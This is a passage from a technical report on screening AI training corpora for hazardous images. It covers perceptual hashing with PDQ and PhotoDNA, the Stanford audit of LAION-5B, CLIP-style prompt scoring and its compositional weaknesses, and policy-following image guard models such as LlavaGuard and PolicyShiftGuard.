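Some pictures are hazardous on their own because they include the necessary context. In a labelled process diagram, arrows show the order of steps and labels give the quantities. An infographic can fit a whole procedure into numbered panels. A photographed page, a lecture slide or a screenshot is text in image form, so a filter mainly has to read the words. A technical drawing may need few words if its shape and dimensions are what matter, as with gun parts. A single video frame can also be enough if it shows the full list of steps, although the filter then has to select that frame.

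A filter can reasonably classify pictures like these one at a time, without the surrounding page or the rest of the video. They are also the closest visual equivalent of the documents that *Deep Ignorance* removed, so a developer with a working text filter could sensibly start with them.

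## Matching images against databases of known material

If someone has already judged a picture, a filter can recognise copies of it without interpreting the content. Child-protection organisations keep lists of known abuse images, and internet companies automatically compare uploaded files with them. Researchers have also used the lists to check the LAION-5B dataset. Matching only finds copies of listed pictures, so it could help against weapons-relevant procedures only if someone compiled a list of images showing them.

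The simplest databases contain cryptographic hashes, short strings of characters that an algorithm such as MD5 computes from a file. Identical files always produce the same string, but changing a single pixel produces a completely different one, so a picture no longer matches after a website resizes or recompresses it. A perceptual hash changes little after such edits.

### How PDQ compares two pictures

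PDQ is a perceptual hash that Facebook, now Meta, released as open-source software in 2019. It works in four steps:

1. It shrinks the picture to at most 512 by 512 pixels and converts it to shades of grey.
2. It smooths the picture and reduces it to a grid of 64 by 64 values.
3. It applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the grid as a sum of wave patterns, from broad areas of light and dark to fine detail. It keeps a block of 16 by 16 values that describe the broadest patterns.
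4. It finds the median of these 256 values, then writes 1 for each value above the median and 0 for the rest.

PDQ converts an image into a string of 256 bits, called a hash. To compare two images, a program counts the positions at which their hashes differ, a number known as the Hamming distance. The short strings 10110010 and 10010011, for example, differ in two positions. Meta's documentation recommends treating two PDQ hashes as a match if they differ in 31 positions or fewer.

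Two unrelated pictures should almost never have hashes that differ in 31 or fewer of their 256 bits. If each pair of bits is as likely to differ as to agree, unrelated hashes differ in 256 × ½ = 128 positions on average, with a standard deviation of √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8. A distance of 31 is about 12 standard deviations below the average, and the probability of a distance that small occurring by chance is roughly 1 in 10³⁷. At that rate, comparing 5 billion pictures with a list of 16 million should produce no accidental matches.

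According to *Perceptual hashing technology*, a guide from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, perceptual hashing measures how similar two images are, not whether they depict the same thing. Technical diagrams may be especially prone to false matches. Two flowcharts drawn from the same template but with different labels would look nearly identical on a 64 by 64 grid, where small print disappears. A filter could therefore remove a harmless flowchart because it resembles a hazardous one on its list.

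### PhotoDNA and its errors

PhotoDNA is an older hash that companies widely use to find abuse imagery. Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed it in 2009. Each hash has 1,152 bits, which a program treats as a list of numbers, and two pictures match if the distance between their lists falls below a threshold. Microsoft has never published the algorithm or its threshold, but earlier researchers recommended a threshold between 150 and 175 and reported that it would find more than 99% of copies with no false matches.

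Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, found much higher error rates. They ran leaked PhotoDNA code on 202,599 celebrity portraits, of which they had identified at least 4,629 as duplicates or near-duplicates:

| Threshold | False matches | Share of duplicates missed |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1 | 24.1% |
| 175 | 32 | 17.8% |

The share missed may overstate how often true copies would be missed, because the near-duplicates included separate photographs of a person in almost the same pose. A set of pictures without people produced no false matches. Portraits are harder to tell apart because they resemble one another, so many bits of their hashes vary together. At a threshold of 150, PhotoDNA's 1,152 bits separated the portraits only about as well as 34 independent bits would have. Slides, charts and scanned pages also resemble one another, so the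 coin-toss calculation for PDQ probably underestimates their false matches.

McKeown and Buchanan, who compared PDQ and other image hashes on a million images, noted that there was little public evaluation of how well these methods cope with edited copies.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel were concerned about systems that scan people's phones, where a false match could lead to an accusation against an innocent person. When a developer screens a training corpus, a false match removes only one picture, so the developer can choose a looser threshold than a company that reports its users to the authorities.

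### Matching video

Facebook developed a video hash, TMK+PDQF, with academics from the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia, according to Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019). TMK+PDQF computes PDQ's 256 values for a series of frames but preserves more detail by not rounding them to 0s and 1s. It then averages each value over the whole video and adds averages weighted by time, so the signature also reflects when things happen.

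The video signature takes up 256 kilobytes, whereas a PDQ image hash takes up 32 bytes. The signature's first kilobyte holds plain averages, which are enough to tell almost all videos apart.

Meta also distributes vPDQ, which hashes individual frames and counts how many similar frames two videos share. This probably works better for excerpts than averaging across a whole video, because a two-minute clip from an hour-long lecture shares its frames with the original but may have quite different averages.

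### Who keeps the lists

In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) receives reports of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and shares hashes of known images. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in the UK and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) also keep hash lists. These organisations can do work that would be illegal for almost anyone else. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), the IWF has an agreement with British prosecutors that allows it to download, view and hold such images. Most US institutions are not allowed to view them, even to check a match.

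LAION (2024), the non-profit that publishes LAION-5B, obtained 14 million MD5 image hashes from C3P and 2.2 million from the IWF. Each recompressed copy of a picture has its own MD5 hash, so there are probably fewer distinct pictures than hashes.

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, runs a shared hash database for terrorist content. Member companies keep the pictures and videos and share only the hashes. They may add hashes of material from groups on the United Nations terrorism sanctions list, attackers' footage of their own attacks, manifestos and branded extremist publications.

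GIFCT's database is the closest of these to a list of weapons-making material because one of its labels covers recruitment and instruction. But an item generally qualifies because of its link to a terrorist group or attack, so an anonymous technical diagram would probably not qualify, however dangerous.

### The audit of LAION-5B

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studies online harms, published an audit of LAION-5B. The dataset contains links to pictures rather than the pictures themselves, along with captions, NSFW scores and other data about each image. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined several methods, which he described in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

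1. He selected entries that LAION's own classifier rated most likely to be NSFW and sent their links to Microsoft's PhotoDNA service, which fetched each picture and checked it against known abuse images.
2. C3P staff looked at the matches to confirm them.
3. He searched the dataset for pictures whose embeddings were closest to the confirmed ones, a looser kind of matching, and sent those to PhotoDNA as well.
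4. A classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, scored pictures that PhotoDNA had not matched, and C3P checked the highest-scoring ones.
5. He compared a list of cryptographic hashes from NCMEC with the hashes in the dataset's metadata, which can find a listed picture even after it has gone offline.

The similarity search found images that the first pass had missed. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that 27 PhotoDNA matches in one part of the dataset led to 2,773 similar candidates. About 1,954 of the candidates were still online, and 88 of those matched known abuse images, although only 43 of the 88 were distinct.

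Across the dataset, Thiel found 3,226 suspected items, and outside experts validated 1,008 of them. He described the count as a significant underestimate. The hash lists were incomplete, about 30% of the links he checked were dead, and LAION's NSFW classifier had determined which pictures he checked first. He told Hendrix his gut feeling was that the true number could be two to five times higher.

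PhotoDNA's service accepted only five requests per second by default, so checking all 5.85 billion links would have taken about 37 years. Thiel made the audit feasible by first selecting images by NSFW score, but that method would not work for weapons-relevant diagrams.

### What LAION removed

LAION withdrew the dataset when the audit appeared and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It had already computed MD5 and SHA-1 hashes for the original images in early 2023, so it could compare these with the lists from its partners without opening any suspected link:

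| Source of the list | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

Some entries matched more than one list, and the total was 2,236 links, or 0.000038% of the dataset. Thiel's short list produced the most matches, presumably because he compiled it while auditing the same dataset.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on links to CSAM known to its partners, since many of the links are probably dead. The bound covers only exact copies of listed files, so it leaves out resized copies, which would have different MD5 hashes, and abuse images that nobody had reported.

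LAION also removed about 65 million entries that had both a very high NSFW score and suspicious keywords in their text. A stricter version of Re-LAION-5B leaves out about 176 million entries. These larger removals solved a problem that Thiel had raised with Hendrix. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a public dataset, so removing only the links to abuse images would have revealed which links they were. The larger removals hide those links among millions of harmless ones.

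LAION had filtered for illegal content before the original release, but concluded from the audit that current filters alone are not reliable enough. It now recommends that dataset builders obtain hash lists from expert organisations. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* also recommends checking future datasets against known lists.

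### Pictures that are not on a list

If a list contains a photograph of a red bicycle leaning against a wall, PDQ should recognise a smaller or recompressed copy of that photograph. Another photograph of the same bicycle, taken from across the street, has a different pattern of light and dark, so its hash does not match.

Hash matching has a serious gap for weapons-relevant procedures, because the same information can appear in many forms. Someone can redraw a diagram, photograph it at an angle or film the steps it describes, and a hash of the original diagram will not match any of the three versions. Thorn (2025) recommends hash matching for known CSAM and a predictive classifier for suspected new material. A weapons filter would need a similar combination, and its classifier would have to catch most of the material because few items would be on a list at first.

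### Why a weapons list would be hard to build

The child-protection lists rely on laws that define a category of illegal images and on organisations with permission to examine them. There is no equivalent system for images of weapons-relevant procedures. Many of these images are legal to own and have legitimate uses in teaching or industry. Others are classified or subject to export controls, so sharing them with reviewers abroad could break the law. No hotline has a mandate to collect such images from the public and rule on them.

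Storing the images is also a difficulty, because a collection that specialists had assembled and checked would be more dangerous than the same pictures scattered across the web. A thief would not have to work out which pictures were accurate. A list of hashes would be safer because a company can use it without holding the originals.

Even a hash list gives away some information. Anyone with the list could hash several competing diagrams and learn which one the specialists considered dangerous. If the list used MD5, they could also find links to the pictures by comparing it with the hashes in a public dataset's metadata, as LAION did. Perceptual hashes reveal more. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel note that researchers have used neural networks to partly reconstruct pictures from PhotoDNA hashes.

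LAION suggests that hash lists could be shared publicly if their compilers mixed in large numbers of irrelevant hashes. This would hide which entries matter, but it would also remove harmless pictures from every corpus that used the list. Someone could still narrow down the relevant entries by running a classifier over the matching pictures. A private list, or one shared among a few laboratories under strict access rules, seems more realistic.

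### Removing copies of pictures already found

Hashing is most useful after another filter or an expert has found a hazardous image. A hazardous diagram may appear on many websites, and the images that Thiel found in LAION-5B were sometimes repeated up to eight times. Once a specialist has judged one copy, a developer can add its hash to a list and use the list to remove other copies and check later web crawls, so specialists need to judge each picture only once.

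The developer can also group near-identical pictures beforehand so that the specialists review only one from each group. The groups would need spot checks, since diagrams that share a template may have different labels.

PDQ is well suited to such a list because its code is public. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019), which tests the two algorithms from a law-enforcement perspective, describes their release as welcome partly because organisations could use them to share information about known files.

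A short list should produce few accidental matches. If PhotoDNA's false-match rate on portraits at a threshold of 150 held for a whole corpus, a list of 10,000 pictures would wrongly remove about 500 pictures in every billion. The estimate is rough because it rests on a single false match. Reviewers' mistakes could do more harm, because a harmless textbook figure wrongly added to the list would be removed from the corpus along with all its copies.

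## Scoring images by their similarity to a text description

To catch a picture that is on no hash list, a filter has to analyze what the picture shows. CLIP-style models, which can compare any picture with any short written description, are a cheap way to do this. A developer describes what to look for, and the model scores every picture in the corpus by how well it fits the description. The developer needs no labelled examples to start.

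### How the score works

A CLIP-style model has two encoders, one for images and one for text, which produce embeddings of the same length. OpenAI introduced the original, CLIP, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained it on about 400 million web images with accompanying text. Each training step used 32,768 image-text pairs and adjusted the encoders to move each image's embedding closer to that of its own text and further from those of the other 32,767 texts. After training, the embedding of a new photograph of a dog is close to that of the words "a photo of a dog".

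The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For an image embedding x and a text embedding t, it is

sim(x, t) = (x · t) / (|x| |t|)

The formula multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry, adds up the results, and divides the sum by the product of the embeddings' lengths. The similarity is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In CLIP, even a picture and its caption typically score only about 0.3.

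Such a number means little by itself, so a developer usually compares the picture with several descriptions (called prompts) and turns the similarities s₁, s₂, … into probabilities with a softmax:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / τ) / [exp(s₁ / τ) + exp(s₂ / τ) + …]

The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity affect the score. CLIP learned its temperature during training, with a lower limit of 0.01. At that limit, raising a prompt's similarity by 0.01 multiplies its odds against another prompt by about 2.7.

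Suppose a developer wants to find pictures of people making dangerous chemicals, and the corpus contains a photograph of a school chemistry class. The table shows invented similarities and the resulting probabilities at a temperature of 0.01, with and without a prompt about chemistry lessons:

| Prompt | Similarity | Probability without the lesson prompt | Probability with the lesson prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
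| "a photo of someone making a dangerous chemical" | 0.24 | 99.3% | 4.7% |
| "a photo of a family at home" | 0.19 | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| "a photo of a landscape" | 0.15 | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| "a photo of a chemistry lesson" | 0.27 | not used | 95.2% |

When the only alternatives are a home and a landscape, the hazardous prompt gets by far the highest probability because neither alternative involves chemistry. Adding the lesson prompt cuts the hazardous prompt's probability to 4.7%, although the photograph and its similarity to the hazardous prompt have not changed. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter flags the photograph with the shorter list but not with the longer one. At a threshold of 0.02, it flags the photograph with either list.

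Rewording a prompt can have just as large an effect. If adding "in a laboratory" to the hazardous prompt increased its similarity score to 0.28, its probability against all three harmless prompts would rise from 4.7% to 73%.

*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer family of Google DeepMind encoders trained to predict whether each image-text pair matches, independently of other pairs. This makes a prompt's score less dependent on the rest of the list. The probability for one prompt is 1 / (1 + exp(−(s/τ + b))), where b is a constant learned in training. Adding a lesson prompt would leave the hazardous prompt's score unchanged, so the developer could set a threshold for each prompt. The classroom photograph might still score high on both prompts.

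### Choosing the words

Single words make poor prompts because many have several meanings. CLIP's developers give the examples of "crane", which can be a bird or a machine, and "boxer", which can be a dog or an athlete. "Plant" and "culture" would be similarly ambiguous in a weapons filter. Putting each label into the sentence "A photo of a …" raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 different phrasings added another 3.5 points. The averaged prompt takes no more computation per image than a single one, because the developer computes the average once and compares every image with it.

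Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, ranked about a million still frames from web videos by similarity to each of 190 search phrases, then edited the phrases slightly and ranked the frames again. Synonyms and paraphrases changed the top results a lot, and even adding a full stop changed them somewhat. A model that used a large language model as its text encoder coped better with paraphrases but did badly when the phrase was cut down to keywords.

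The rankings changed in this experiment, but they did not necessarily get worse. Pictures near a filter's threshold will cross it when the wording changes, so two developers who word the same policy differently would remove different pictures. Any recall or precision figure applies only to the exact prompts used to measure it.

### Prompt lists, example images and trained classifiers

A developer can write a separate prompt for each kind of unwanted picture and flag a picture if its similarity to any prompt exceeds that prompt's threshold. Extra prompts add little computation because the model embeds each picture only once, then makes one quick comparison per prompt.

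Contrast prompts describe harmless pictures that resemble the unwanted ones, such as the chemistry lesson in the table. They reduce false positives, but someone has to anticipate each lookalike. They can also reduce recall, since a hazardous procedure filmed in a teaching laboratory would match the lesson prompt too.

Developers can use example images instead of text. They average the embeddings of a few known pictures and look for other images with embeddings close to that average, as in *MONET*'s audit and Thiel's search of LAION-5B. This avoids the wording problem, but the examples may not make clear which feature the developer is looking for. The average of a few photographs of bicycles against red walls might capture bicycles or red walls.

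With more labelled pictures, the developer can train a **linear classifier** on the embeddings. It learns a weight for each number in the embedding, collected in a list w, and a constant b, and computes the probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

Training a linear classifier is quick because the large encoders stay fixed. A set of text prompts is also a kind of linear classifier, with weights that come from the text encoder. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* estimates how many labelled pictures per class a trained linear classifier needs to match the prompts. Across a range of image collections, the median was 5.4, but the figure varied from less than one to 184. Linear classifiers trained on all the available pictures beat the prompts by 10 to 25 percentage points on most collections.

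A developer with a few dozen well-chosen examples of each class would often do better to train a classifier than to keep improving prompts.

### Q16, a classifier for offensive pictures

Q16 is an early classifier trained on CLIP embeddings. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, built it to help dataset creators fill in a standard questionnaire about their data. Question 16 asks whether any of the data might offend, insult, threaten or otherwise upset someone who viewed it directly.

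The team started with the written prompts "This image is about something positive" and "… negative", which did about as well as an older image classifier trained on the full set of labelled pictures. It then replaced the two text embeddings with two lists of numbers and, keeping both of CLIP's encoders fixed, adjusted those numbers until the softmax gave the right answers, so the lists no longer correspond to any sentence.

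The training pictures came from the Socio-Moral Image Database, in which 2,716 people rated how morally good or bad 2,941 pictures seemed. Accuracy rose above 90% with only 60 of these pictures. With about 1,500, it reached 96.3% on pictures held out from training, compared with 85% for the best of the older image models. This suggests that CLIP had already learned a good deal about unpleasant scenes from web captions and so needed few training examples.

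The 96.3% is a limited measure of filtering because the team used only pictures with clearly bad ratings (962) or clearly good ones (712), leaving out the neutral pictures in between. Most pictures in a web corpus are neutral, and far fewer than half are bad.

Schramowski and colleagues audited ImageNet with a stricter version of the classifier, trained on only the worst-rated pictures. It still flagged 40,501 images, about 3% of the collection. The largest groups were gas masks (797), guillotines (783) and revolvers (725), and the flagged images also included ticks and spiders. The classifier found disturbing pictures that an earlier manual survey had missed, such as scenes of injured people. Schramowski and colleagues recommended that people review the flagged pictures rather than remove them automatically, because the classifier mostly reflects the moral judgements of the people who rated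 its training set.

Q16 is trained to detect the wrong thing for weapons-relevant procedures, because process diagrams don't look alarming. Its training method could still be useful to a developer with as few as 60 suitable pictures. It would probably need more, though, because web captions often describe scenes as violent but seldom describe diagrams as hazardous.

### Where the embeddings fall short

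CLIP's developers compared its ability to classify images from written prompts with that of linear classifiers trained on the output of an older image model. CLIP scored more than 20 points higher at naming dishes and car models but more than 10 points lower on flower species and aircraft variants. It was also weak at sorting satellite photographs, counting objects and finding tumours in slides of lymph node tissue.

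The tissue slides are the closest of these tests to scientific imagery. CLIP's developers point out that most people could not read them either, so a poor score from prompts alone is unsurprising. But linear classifiers trained on CLIP embeddings also did poorly on tumours and counting, which suggests that better prompts would not be enough. Recognising a laboratory is like naming a scene, which CLIP does well, but telling one chemical process from another is probably more like reading a tissue slide.

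*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduces ARO, a benchmark of more than 50,000 cases that tests how well models handle word order, relations and properties. In one part, the model must choose between two captions for a photograph that differ only in the order of the two objects, such as a horse eating grass or grass eating a horse. CLIP chose correctly in 61% of cases involving verbs and 56% involving positions, where guessing yields 50%. When the captions swapped the properties of two objects, it was right in 62% of cases.

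The training method explains much of this. When the team shuffled the words in captions, most models still matched captions to photographs almost as accurately. In a batch of unrelated pictures, the words "horse" and "grass" are usually enough to find the right one, so training does little to teach a model which is eating which. Technical diagrams depend heavily on such relations. "A hose from the tank to the pump" and "a hose from the pump to the tank" describe different machines but would get nearly the same score.

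CLIP can give visibly different pictures nearly identical embeddings. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) built a benchmark, *MMVP*, from pairs of such pictures. It selected pairs whose CLIP embeddings had a similarity above 0.95 but whose embeddings from DINOv2, a model trained on pictures without text, had a similarity below 0.6. The benchmark consists of simple questions about the differences between the pictures, such as which way a dog is facing. People answered 95.7% of them correctly.

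In a second test, models had to match each picture in a pair with the right description. Ten versions of CLIP-style models got between 19% and 39% of the pairs right. Larger models did better on colour and the state of an object, but hardly any better on direction, quantity, position or viewpoint. The test shows that two visibly different pictures can have nearly identical embeddings, which neither a prompt nor a linear classifier is likely to separate reliably. It doesn't measure how common such pairs are in a corpus, because the team deliberately looked for failures.

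CLIP can read some of the words printed in an image, and they affect its embeddings. Q16 flagged ImageNet photographs of ordinary objects, including a pay phone, because they had offensive words on them. Printed words could therefore raise or lower an image's score. A hazardous diagram headed "Chemistry for beginners" might move closer to a lesson prompt, and a harmless warning poster might move closer to a weapons prompt.

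CLIP-style models are also poor at reading text in images. In the matching test from *Eyes Wide Shut?*, pairs that differed in their printed text were among the hardest, and no model got more than 4 of the 15 right. Part of the problem is that many of these encoders shrink every picture to a square of 224 or 256 pixels per side, which makes the small print on a scanned page illegible.

### How much newer encoders have repaired

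Models have become better at recognizing ordinary objects. The largest SigLIP 2 model correctly labels 85.0% of ImageNet photographs from text prompts alone, compared with 75.5% for a large version of CLIP. Some SigLIP 2 models also accept more detailed images and keep their original proportions, which should help with documents.

Progress on relations is harder to judge because it depends on the test. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) retrained CLIP to capture how the parts of a caption fit together. Its scores on the ARO benchmark rose by 14.4 points for relations, 5.8 for properties and 21.9 for word order.

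*Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that such gains carry over to unfamiliar pictures. The researchers generated pairs of simple 3D scenes that differ in one respect, such as which of two objects is red, and wrote a caption for each scene. A model scores on a pair only if it matches both pictures to their captions and both captions to their pictures. CLIP scored 1.4 out of 100. The two SigLIP 2 models scored 4.5 and 4.8, and two versions of Perception Encoder, another recent model, scored 8.5 and 3.8. Five models that other teams had retrained to handle relations scored between 1.2 and 1.8, although most had improved clearly on tests with natural photographs.

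Random guessing would score 16.7. A model that gives both pictures nearly the same embedding will match both to the same caption and fail every time, which probably explains the scores below chance.

The same team found that the models already contain much of the missing information. They cut each picture into overlapping regions, split the caption into phrases such as "black cat" and "white dog", matched each phrase with its best region and averaged the similarities. Scores rose to between 25 and 56 without retraining. Nearly all of the gain came from colour and material. No model scored above 18.1 on differences in size or above 20.2 on differences in quantity, and these are often what matter in a technical drawing. The method also has to embed every region separately, so it loses much of the speed that makes these models attractive.

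Newer encoders do better on tests that use natural photographs, but only when choosing a caption for a given picture. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports that a SigLIP 2 model chose the right caption for both pictures in a pair 72.8% of the time. It chose the right picture for both captions only 24.6% of the time, about the same as the 25% expected from guessing. This second, harder task is closer to what a filter does, which is to decide which pictures fit a fixed description.

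Longer descriptions can also lower accuracy. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on choosing the correct caption for a photograph over four wrong ones. When the wrong captions changed a property such as a colour, each extra property in the caption lowered accuracy by about 3 points for SigLIP 2 and 4 for Perception Encoder. Another experiment compared one caption containing several facts with separate short captions for each fact. For captions about objects and their properties, SigLIP 2 got every fact right 12.7 points more often with separate captions.

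A developer should therefore prefer several short prompts to one detailed sentence. Prompts have to be short anyway, because CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 76 tokens and SigLIP 2's accepts 64. That is a few dozen words, too few for a written policy with definitions and exceptions.

### First stage or final decision

CLIP-style scores are good for identifying the kind of picture but are a poor guide to what it would teach. They are therefore suited to the first stage of a cascade, in which a filter that needs little compute processes every picture and passes suspicious ones to a filter that needs more. The prompts in the first stage would describe broad topics, such as laboratory equipment or labelled process diagrams, and the next filter would judge whether a picture is hazardous. *Deep Ignorance* used a blocklist as the equivalent first stage for text.

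The tests above do not show that a CLIP-style filter would match the blocklist's 98% recall on weapons-relevant pictures. Recall matters more than precision in a first stage, because later filters can restore a harmless picture that was flagged by mistake but never receive a weapons-relevant one that the first stage missed. The threshold should therefore be low, and the developer should check it on harmless stand-ins, such as diagrams of how to build a bicycle wheel, including hand-drawn versions, photographs taken at an angle and small figures on scanned pages. The threshold is low enough when the filter flags nearly all of them.

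Scanned pages, slides and screenshots need separate handling because a CLIP-style model probably represents most of them as pages of text, whatever their subject. Topic prompts would therefore miss many of them. A prompt such as "a scanned page of printed text" could instead identify them by format, so that text-recognition software can read the words.

Using the score as the only filter is defensible if a developer is willing to lose a whole topic. For example, a developer could remove every picture that resembles a chemistry laboratory, but this would also remove teaching material, and any bias in the encoder's similarity scores would affect which pictures were removed. Keeping ordinary chemistry would require a threshold that separates a lesson from a weapons procedure using the same glassware, and the embeddings of the two may hardly differ.

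## Vision-language models that judge an image against a written policy

An image guard model can accept a picture and several pages of rules, far more text than a CLIP-style encoder accepts, and write out whether the picture breaks any of them. These models are the most flexible visual filters available, but their published scores range from above 90% to almost zero, sometimes for the same model on different tests.

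### From a policy to a rating

LlavaGuard, from Helff and colleagues, has a typical design. Its prompt contains a policy with nine categories, each listing what an image "should not" contain and what it "can" contain. The model rates the image safe or unsafe, picks the category that fits best, and gives a short rationale for the rating, all in a fixed format that a program can sort and count.

A guard model writes its answer one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability, so the rating can also serve as a score. Ant Group, in *SingGuard*, measures the model's confidence by comparing the probabilities of the two possible ratings. For a filter, the useful version is

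score = p(unsafe) / [p(safe) + p(unsafe)]

If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.30 and "safe" 0.60, the score is 0.33. The model would write "safe", but a developer with a threshold of 0.2 would flag the picture. Ant Group warns that this confidence may be unreliable on material unlike the training data, so a developer would have to choose the threshold using examples of the specific hazard.

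A guard model should apply only the rules in its prompt. By design, SingGuard may rate an image safe if the policy leaves out the relevant risk. A developer whose policy never mentions weapons-making should expect such a model to pass hazardous diagrams, even if it could have recognised them.

### Policy exceptions

Under a policy that prohibits pictures of people cycling without a helmet, a photograph of a bareheaded cyclist is unsafe. If the developer declares the helmet category exempt, the same photograph becomes safe. This kind of policy exception tests whether the model uses the policy or has merely learned which pictures tend to be bad.

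Helff and colleagues built exceptions into LlavaGuard's training data. They took images their annotators rated unsafe, declared the violated category exempt in the prompt, and changed the label to safe. They also made samples that exempted up to three unrelated categories and kept the unsafe label, because otherwise the model could have learned that any exemption means "safe".

To measure this ability, the team calculated the policy exception rate (PER), the share of exception samples that a model rates correctly. They combined it with balanced accuracy (Acc) in a policy exception score:

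PES = 2 × PER × Acc / (PER + Acc)

This score can make a useless model look good. A program that rates everything safe solves every exception and has a balanced accuracy of 50%, so it scores 67%. Llama Guard 3 Vision, an earlier conversation guard from Meta, scored almost the same, at 66.9%. A low score is more informative. ImageGuard, another image moderation model, scored 27%, which implies that it solved only about one exception in six. It also performed about equally well with its own policy and with LlavaGuard's, so the policy text seems to have had little effect on its ratings.

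### LlavaGuard's accuracy and audits

LlavaGuard's dataset has 5,466 annotated samples, of which 4,571 are for training, 71 for validation and 824 for testing. Helff and colleagues tested two sizes of LlavaGuard, with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, against other models:

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B, the untuned base model | 60.81% | 29.17% | 75.00% |
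| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 50.28% | 0.56% | 100% |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 66.92% | 45.24% | 47.50% |
| ImageGuard | 70.98% | 83.33% | 60.98% |
| GPT-4o | 72.92% | 55.99% | 81.05% |
| LlavaGuard 0.5B | 88.70% | 86.67% | 87.89% |
| LlavaGuard 7B | 90.84% | 91.39% | 87.97% |

The small model scores only about two points below the large one, which matters when a developer has billions of pictures to screen. The published figures imply that both versions wrongly flagged between 9% and 10% of the safe samples. That rate would be far too high for screening a web corpus, but the test deliberately includes pictures close to the line between safe and unsafe. The large model's balanced accuracy was 87.8% on borderline samples and 93.9% on clear ones.

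The team also had three colleagues check LlavaGuard's assessments of 105 images each, drawn from several datasets. The colleagues agreed with 88% of the ratings, 87% of the categories and 81% of the rationales, but they saw the model's answer before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree.

In the team's ImageNet audit, LlavaGuard assigned about 105,000 of the 1.3 million images to one of its nine categories and rated about 20,000 (1.5% of the collection) unsafe, including 11,000 flagged for weapons or drugs. The untuned base model flagged 23,000 images under the same policy, but only 22% of LlavaGuard's flagged images were among them. LlavaGuard's choices looked better in the examples the team inspected, but nobody has labelled the whole collection, so the number of unsafe images LlavaGuard missed is unknown.

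Developers have applied the same idea to training data. In 2025, one team removed 7,531 toxic images from the pretraining data of LLaVA, an open family of VLMs, but a diagram of a hazardous process would probably not count as toxic.

### Training a model to follow different rules

LlavaGuard's exceptions can only switch off whole categories. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests larger policy changes with a benchmark called SafeEditBench. Its five policies range from one that permits everything to one that prohibits any picture of a kiss. The researchers took about 60 unsafe images from LlavaGuard's test set and used an image editor to change only the offending detail, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People labelled both versions of each image under all five policies.

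A general model fine-tuned on the most permissive policy learned to rate everything safe, whatever policy it received. Fine-tuning on the strictest policy raised the F1 score on that policy from 70 to 84 and changed the scores on the other four by less than 7 points. The untuned model was already poor at some of those four policies, scoring 21 on one that permits sexually suggestive pictures but prohibits extreme violence.

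The team first trained its own model, SafeGuard-VL, to describe unsafe details in about 100,000 images without rating them. The team then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model whenever its rating matched the correct label under the policy in the prompt, which made correct ratings more likely.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, trained on pairs of prompts instead. Both prompts in a pair contain the same image, but one policy blocks it (q⁺) and the other allows it (q⁻). If s(q) is the model's score for "unsafe", the training adds the penalty

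L = max(0, m − [s(q⁺) − s(q⁻)])

The penalty falls to zero once the score under the blocking policy is at least m higher than the score under the permissive one. With m = 1 and scores of 0.4 and 0.1, the penalty is 0.7. A model that ignores the policy gives both prompts the same score, so its penalty is always m. Removing the penalty cut the 7-billion-parameter model's average F1 from 76.9 to 59.2.

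The team tested models on 2,000 combinations of image and policy, using 265 images and 28 policies for settings such as medical education, journalism and family-safe platforms. In addition to F1, it calculated a policy shift score. This score takes pairs in which the same image should get opposite ratings and counts a pair only if the model gets both right:

| Model | Average F1 | Policy shift score |
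|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 36.1 | 4.5 |
| SafeGuard-VL, reinforcement learning only | 51.0 | 4.0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard 7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner-VL has a respectable F1 but almost never changes its rating when the policy changes. The general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google change their ratings far more often than the specialised guards, even without fine-tuning for this task. Newer general-purpose models would probably score higher still.

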